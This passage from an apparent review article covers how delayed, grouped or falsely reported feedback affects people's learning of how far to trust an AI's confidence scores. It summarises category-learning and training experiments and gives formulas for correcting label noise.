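Students did best on questions from the scratch-off quiz, worse on those from the two reviewed quizzes and worst on those without feedback. After the exam, they were also best at picking out the questions they had originally got wrong when those came from the scratch-off quiz. They did this better after the next-day review than after the same-day one, so a longer delay did not always weaken memory.

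The experiment suggests that delay harms retention, but students with the scratch-off form also had to keep trying until they found each right answer, which may have helped them as much as the timing did. The test statistic for exam scores implies that the answer format explained a little over half of the variation it could have, a very large effect. But that figure also covers the two formats without feedback, so it does not measure the effect of delay.

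### Waits of a few seconds

Psychologists have studied shorter delays in category learning. In a typical experiment, a person sees a striped patch, presses a key for category A or B, and then learns whether the choice was right. In some tasks, the categories follow a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "thin stripes are A". In "information-integration" tasks, the right answer depends on combining the width and angle of the stripes in a way that is hard to describe, and people learn it more by feel.

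*A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) reviews experiments on delayed feedback. People learned rules equally well with feedback delays of up to ten seconds, but delays of 2.5 seconds or more severely impaired learning on information-integration tasks. In a 2003 experiment by Maddox and colleagues, people who received feedback after half a second improved with practice, while those who waited 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds showed no sign of learning. Later work by Worthy and colleagues found that a half-second delay was slightly better than either no delay or a one-second delay.

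The harm depended partly on what people saw during the delay. The researchers showed a pattern to stop people from holding the picture in mind. A pattern that resembled the picture lowered accuracy by 20%, and one that did not lowered it by 10%. Telling people the right category after a mistake, instead of only that they were wrong, also reduced the harm. Valentin and colleagues suggest that the dissimilar pattern and the fuller feedback both let people fall back on deliberate memorising.

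They explain the information-integration results biologically. Seeing the picture starts a slow chemical process in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and feedback that the answer was right releases dopamine. The connections behind the choice grow stronger only when these two effects overlap, and feedback that comes several seconds late is too late for that. Their computer model of this process reproduced the pattern of results, but it does not independently explain why a delay of half a second is best, because they set one of the model's time lags to the value that gave the best accuracy at that delay.

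A user who learns to accept an AI's answers above a certain score is learning a rule with one feature, so delaying feedback by a few seconds should make no difference. But a user who develops a feel for which kinds of question the AI gets wrong may be learning in a way closer to the second type. If so, delay would do more harm to this knowledge, which a table of results by confidence level leaves out. This comparison is speculative, because no one in these experiments waited longer than ten seconds for feedback and none of the tasks involved an AI.

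### Results after every six answers

*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) compared a feedback tone after each answer with a series of tones after every six answers. In the deferred condition, people heard one high tone for each right answer in the set, then one low tone for each wrong answer. They could count the tones but could not tell from them which answers had been wrong, so the deferred feedback was a small summary of their accuracy on those six answers.

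Each participant classified 600 pictures, either rectangles filled with dots or simple lines. The table gives accuracy on the last 100. The effect size $d$ is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Pictures and categories | Tone after each answer | Tones after every six | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
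| Rectangles, one-feature rule | 85% | 84% | 0.14 |
| Rectangles, two-feature rule | 76% | 72% | 0.48 |
| Rectangles, two-feature rule, repeat | 75% | 72% | 0.55 |
| Rectangles, information-integration, first experiment | 82% | 71% | 1.24 |
| Rectangles, information-integration, later experiment | 84% | 70% | 1.83 |
| Rectangles, information-integration, repeat | 82% | 70% | 1.58 |
| Lines, two-feature rule | 82% | 74% | about 1 |

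(The last effect size is an estimate from the reported averages and standard deviations.)

Delaying feedback had no measurable effect on learning the simplest rule but greatly harmed information-integration learning. Its effect on two-feature rules is less clear. With rectangles, two experiments each found that delay worsened learning by about half a standard deviation. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they probably indicate a modest harm. With lines, the harm was large, and another experiment with lines found no sign that it differed between two-feature rules and information-integration.

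Le Pelley and colleagues had argued earlier that deferring feedback hurts harder tasks more, whatever kind of learning they involve. Edmunds and colleagues confirmed the earlier results with lines, but their results with rectangles don't fit this explanation. They suspect the rectangles lead people to use only one feature, although they admit this should have happened in both kinds of task.

The table probably understates the harm, because the researchers removed anyone who was still below 60% accuracy at the end. On an information-integration task, they removed 11 of 20 people from one group with deferred feedback and 4 of 22 from a group that heard a tone after each answer. In the experiment with lines and a two-feature rule, they removed 17 people from the deferred group and 3 from the other.

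Even the simplest rule took longer to learn with deferred feedback. Over the first 100 pictures, people who received it were well behind ($d = 0.99$), but they then caught up. Edmunds and colleagues had not planned this comparison and advise caution. If the result holds, it matters to an AI's users, because many will never see several hundred outcomes at one confidence level.

People who learned the one-feature rule from counts of correct answers in sets of six effectively couldn't tell which answers were wrong, but they still reached 84%. They could try a cut-off and keep it if most of the six answers were right. A user can test a cut-off for an AI's scores in the same way, but six results are weak evidence when the AI's accuracy rises only gradually with its score.

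### Feedback at the end of a set of questions

In education, the evidence on whether immediate or delayed feedback works better is mixed. *Timing Is Everything* (Pharmer, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on computer-based training, describes an early meta-analysis in which delayed feedback often worked better in laboratories and immediate feedback in classrooms, and a study across 38 classrooms that found no difference. Metcalfe and colleagues (2009) pointed out that delayed feedback comes closer to the final test, which could explain some of its apparent benefit. When they kept the time between feedback and test equal, schoolchildren still did better with delayed feedback, but university students did equally well with either.

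Pharmer's own experiments compared feedback after each question with feedback after the whole set. In the first, 81 people read short passages from a psychology textbook and answered six questions under each schedule. Both schedules used the same messages, which repeated the question, showed whether the person's answer was right and corrected it if not. Waiting until the end of the set delayed feedback by a few minutes at most. The second experiment, with 114 people, had four blocks of questions and a further test about two days later. In both experiments, some test questions were repeats and others were new questions on the same ideas.

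| Test | Feedback after each question | Feedback after the set | Effect size ($d$), positive if waiting helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, repeated questions, same session | 89% | 92% | 0.19 |
| First experiment, new questions, same session | 70% | 78% | 0.24 |
| Second experiment, blocks 1–2, repeated questions, two days later | 90% | 89% | −0.07 |
| Second experiment, blocks 1–2, new questions, two days later | 63% | 81% | 0.47 |
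| Second experiment, blocks 3–4, repeated questions, two days later | 85% | 86% | 0.05 |
| Second experiment, blocks 3–4, new questions, two days later | 75% | 76% | 0.05 |

Delaying feedback made no difference on repeated questions, and on new ones it either helped or made no difference. The biggest advantage, 18 points after two days, is doubtful because people in those blocks had already done better on the practice questions under the delayed schedule, 88% against 77%, before they received any delayed feedback. Something other than timing must have caused that lead, perhaps easier questions. In the last two blocks, people started eight points behind under the delayed schedule and finished level, so a modest benefit is still possible.

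The dissertation also reports a very large advantage for delayed feedback ($d = 1.41$) on new questions in the same session, for the last two blocks of the second experiment. That figure is unreliable because the accompanying table shows almost no difference. The table also repeats most of the numbers from the table for the test two days later, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong.

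Before the first experiment, 94% of people preferred immediate feedback, and 84% did afterwards. Immediate feedback also made them too optimistic. With feedback after each question, people expected to get 96% of the test right and got 89%. With feedback after the set, they expected 85% and got 92%. The second experiment did not repeat this pattern. In its first two blocks, people's expectations were higher with delayed feedback.

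Pharmer's messages repeated the question, so people could still match each late result to its case. The tones in Edmunds and colleagues' experiments did not, which may explain why deferring feedback hurt learning only in their experiments. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, but the comparison supports attaching the question and the score to every late outcome. All these learners were also memorising facts or categories, and people estimating a rate from many results that vary by chance may respond to delay differently.

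### One outcome for many answers

A late outcome often depends on several answers at once. Suppose a user writes reports that each rely on five AI answers scored 80%, and learns only whether the whole report was free of errors. If errors are independent, 33% of the reports will be error-free when the AI is calibrated, and 17% when its answers are right 70% of the time. By the sample-size formula used above, telling these rates apart takes about 60 reports, or 300 answers, compared with 137 answers when the user learns the result of each one.

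The user also has to work out which answer was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, with 26 people playing a naval battle game. Every minute, the player divided five aircraft between attack and defence after receiving an AI recommendation for each. A game lasted up to seven minutes, so its final score could reflect as many as 14 recommendations. Half of the players also saw a confidence score with each recommendation.

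Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a loss and tended to blame one of the two advisers. As a result, they revised decisions that had little to do with the loss. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution.

The study is small, and no group got feedback after each decision, so it cannot show that the delay caused the misplaced blame. Players saw a running score during the game but not the results of individual recommendations. The final score showed every loss as zero, which hid how bad the loss was. The finding is still plausible, and a user of several AI systems faces the same difficulty when a project fails months after each system contributed to it.

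### When one report in ten is wrong

Delay leaves the evidence intact, but false reports change it. Let $p$ be the true share of answers that are right at some confidence level, and let $e$ be the label noise, the share of outcomes that someone reports wrongly. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a false report, the share that appear right is

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

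| True share right | Appears as, with 5% false reports | Appears as, with 10% false reports | Share of reported errors that are false, with 10% false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 14% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | 21% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 92% |

A perfectly calibrated AI therefore looks overconfident, especially at high scores. If one feedback report in ten is wrong, answers given with 80% confidence appear to be right 74% of the time, answers given with 95% confidence appear to be right 86% of the time, and an AI that never errs appears to be right only 90% of the time.

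The last column matters most to someone who gets case-by-case feedback. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a tenth of the reports are false, about two in three of its reported errors are actually correct answers. A person who loses trust after every reported mistake at high confidence would be reacting mainly to false reports. A reported error at high confidence is worth re-checking before the user draws a conclusion from it, but they can do that only if they know which answer it was.

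Re-checking only the reported errors introduces a small bias in the other direction, because wrong answers reported as right stay in the record. If the true accuracy is 80%, the record would show 82%, which is still much closer than the 74% it would show without re-checking.

False reports also hide real differences. An AI that is right 80% of the time appears as 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time appears as 66%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to eight. Telling them apart takes about 247 cases instead of 137:

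$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.74\times 0.26} + 0.84\sqrt{0.66\times 0.34}}{0.74-0.66}\right)^2 \approx 247$$

That calculation assumes the user knows about the false reports and so expects a calibrated AI's 80% answers to be recorded as correct 74% of the time. A user who doesn't know will compare the record with 80%, and more data will make this user more likely to misjudge the AI, because a larger sample reduces the random error around 74% without moving the average to 80%. After about 370 answers at 80% confidence, this user has an 80% chance of concluding that a calibrated AI is overconfident. At 95% confidence, about 64 answers are enough for the same chance.

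The damage to reliance depends on how users measure their own accuracy. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone, and knows it from reliable sources, would reject answers that a calibrated AI gives with 80% confidence if unreliable reports make them seem right only 74% of the time. If the same reports also cover the user's own answers, the user's 75% will appear as 70%, and the AI will still look better, though its lead shrinks from five points to four. A summary that shows the user's record beside the AI's, based on the same reported outcomes, therefore gives some protection against label noise.

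### Correcting for false reports

When the error rate is known, the formula works backwards:

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

If the observed rate is 74% and a tenth of the reports are wrong, the corrected rate is (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80, or 80%. The correction restores the average but not the lost precision, because it also divides random errors by 0.8, which makes them a quarter larger. At an error rate of 50%, the reports carry no information and the denominator is zero.

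The two kinds of false report are often not equally common. If someone reports a share $a$ of right answers as wrong, and a share $b$ of wrong answers as right, the correction becomes

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

Missed errors are the more likely problem when an answer counts as right until someone complains. Suppose 70% of the answers an AI gives with 80% confidence are right, nobody reports a right answer as wrong, and 30% of the wrong answers go unnoticed. The recorded accuracy will be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 79%, so an overconfident AI will look almost perfectly calibrated. Using the first formula here would make the estimate worse, because it assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be mislabeled.

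Someone also has to estimate the error rate, usually by checking a sample of reports carefully. If 10 of 100 reports prove false, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5.5% to 17%. Correcting an observed accuracy of 74% for those rates gives values from about 77% to 87%, so a user who is right 80% of the time alone can't tell whether the AI is more accurate. A corrected value above 100% is a sign that the assumed error rate is too high. For example, an AI that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 90.5% of the time if 5% of reports are false, and correcting for 10% false reports instead gives 100.6%.

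### Correct reports of chancy events

When a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the outcome is unexpected, but the record of it can still be correct. Over 1,000 such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster will see about 200 dry days. Those days are evidence of calibration, and removing them as noise would make the forecaster look underconfident. But if a faulty gauge gives the wrong reading on one day in ten, the record will show about 740 wet days instead of 800, and the forecaster will seem overconfident.

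Chance limits how confident an AI can justifiably be. No system could predict every speed date with 95% confidence and be right 95% of the time, because the necessary information isn't available. False reports limit how accurate an AI can appear to be, however good it is. Rechecking a case usually distinguishes an unlikely event from a false report, because the second check confirms the event if it happened and corrects the report if it was false.

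The distinction is harder to draw when the "truth" is a judgement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* defined the true type of each white blood cell as the one three specialists had all agreed on, which keeps label noise low. In an ordinary clinic, specialists would disagree about some cells, and a report based on one specialist's opinion would include that specialist's errors.

### An AI's predictions in place of the truth

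The same study tested what people learn when an AI's predictions replace the true outcomes as feedback. Its 300 novices saw the true type of each of the first 100 cells after judging it. For the next 100, they saw the AI's prediction instead, in one of the three versions described earlier. They knew about the change and how accurate the AI was. They then judged 180 cells without feedback or AI, and better probabilities gave them a higher chance of a $4 bonus. The researchers used 120 of those judgements and left out the repeated cells.

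| What learners saw in place of the truth | Calibration term, first phase → last phase (lower is better) | Slope of calibration curve, first phase → last phase (1 is ideal) | Share right, first phase, and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.29 → 0.55 | 70%, +3.8 points |
| Corrected, confident probabilities | 0.062 → little change | 0.28 → little change | 69%, +3.0 points |
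| Yes-or-no predictions | 0.067 → little change | 0.29 → 0.33 | 67%, +2.6 points |

The differences between the groups' gains in accuracy could easily be due to chance. More than 80% of the corrected probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%, so they worked almost like ordinary outcomes, some of them false. Their failure to help therefore matches the research on forecasters, in which outcomes alone rarely taught calibration.

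A further analysis tested whether people had learned which cells deserved more confidence. The researchers fitted a calibration curve to each person's estimates and used it to correct them. If someone had only become more cautious about every cell, the correction would undo the change and leave the estimates no more informative than before. The corrected estimates were slightly more informative, by about the same amount in all three groups, including the group that had never seen a probability. So the learners copied the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells were uncertain. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they judged the result from a graph without a statistical test.

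The experiment does not show how much harm the false labels did, because no group kept seeing the true type in the second phase. The harm was probably small. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a person who is right 70% of the time will still appear to be right 68% of the time. The gains in accuracy could have come from the 100 true labels people saw first, so they do not show that people learned from the AI's labels.

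The AI also called 53.7% of the cells cancerous when half of them were, which implies several times as many false alarms as missed cancers. Learners in all three groups slightly underestimated the chance of cancer at first, but this bias largely disappeared. The AI's false alarms may have contributed to this change, although practice could have too.

Someone learning what an AI's confidence means cannot rely on the same AI to supply the outcomes, because each answer would agree with itself and the AI would appear to be right every time. A second AI helps only if it makes different errors. Suppose the first AI's 80% answers to questions with two possible answers are right 70% of the time, and a second AI that checks them is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the checker will agree with 66% of those answers, and the user can correct for the checker's errors. If the checker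 errs only where the first AI does, it will agree with 80% of them, which matches the stated confidence, so the user will not see the overconfidence. The formulas for correcting label noise fail here if the user measured the checker's error rate on questions where the two AIs do not share mistakes.

When people never learn the outcomes, they judge an AI by how often it agrees with them on questions where they feel confident, as Lu and Yin found in experiments on predicting speed-dating results. People may therefore rely too much on a model that shares their mistakes. Once participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the earlier questions, they relied mostly on that figure, and agreement with their own confident answers no longer had much effect.
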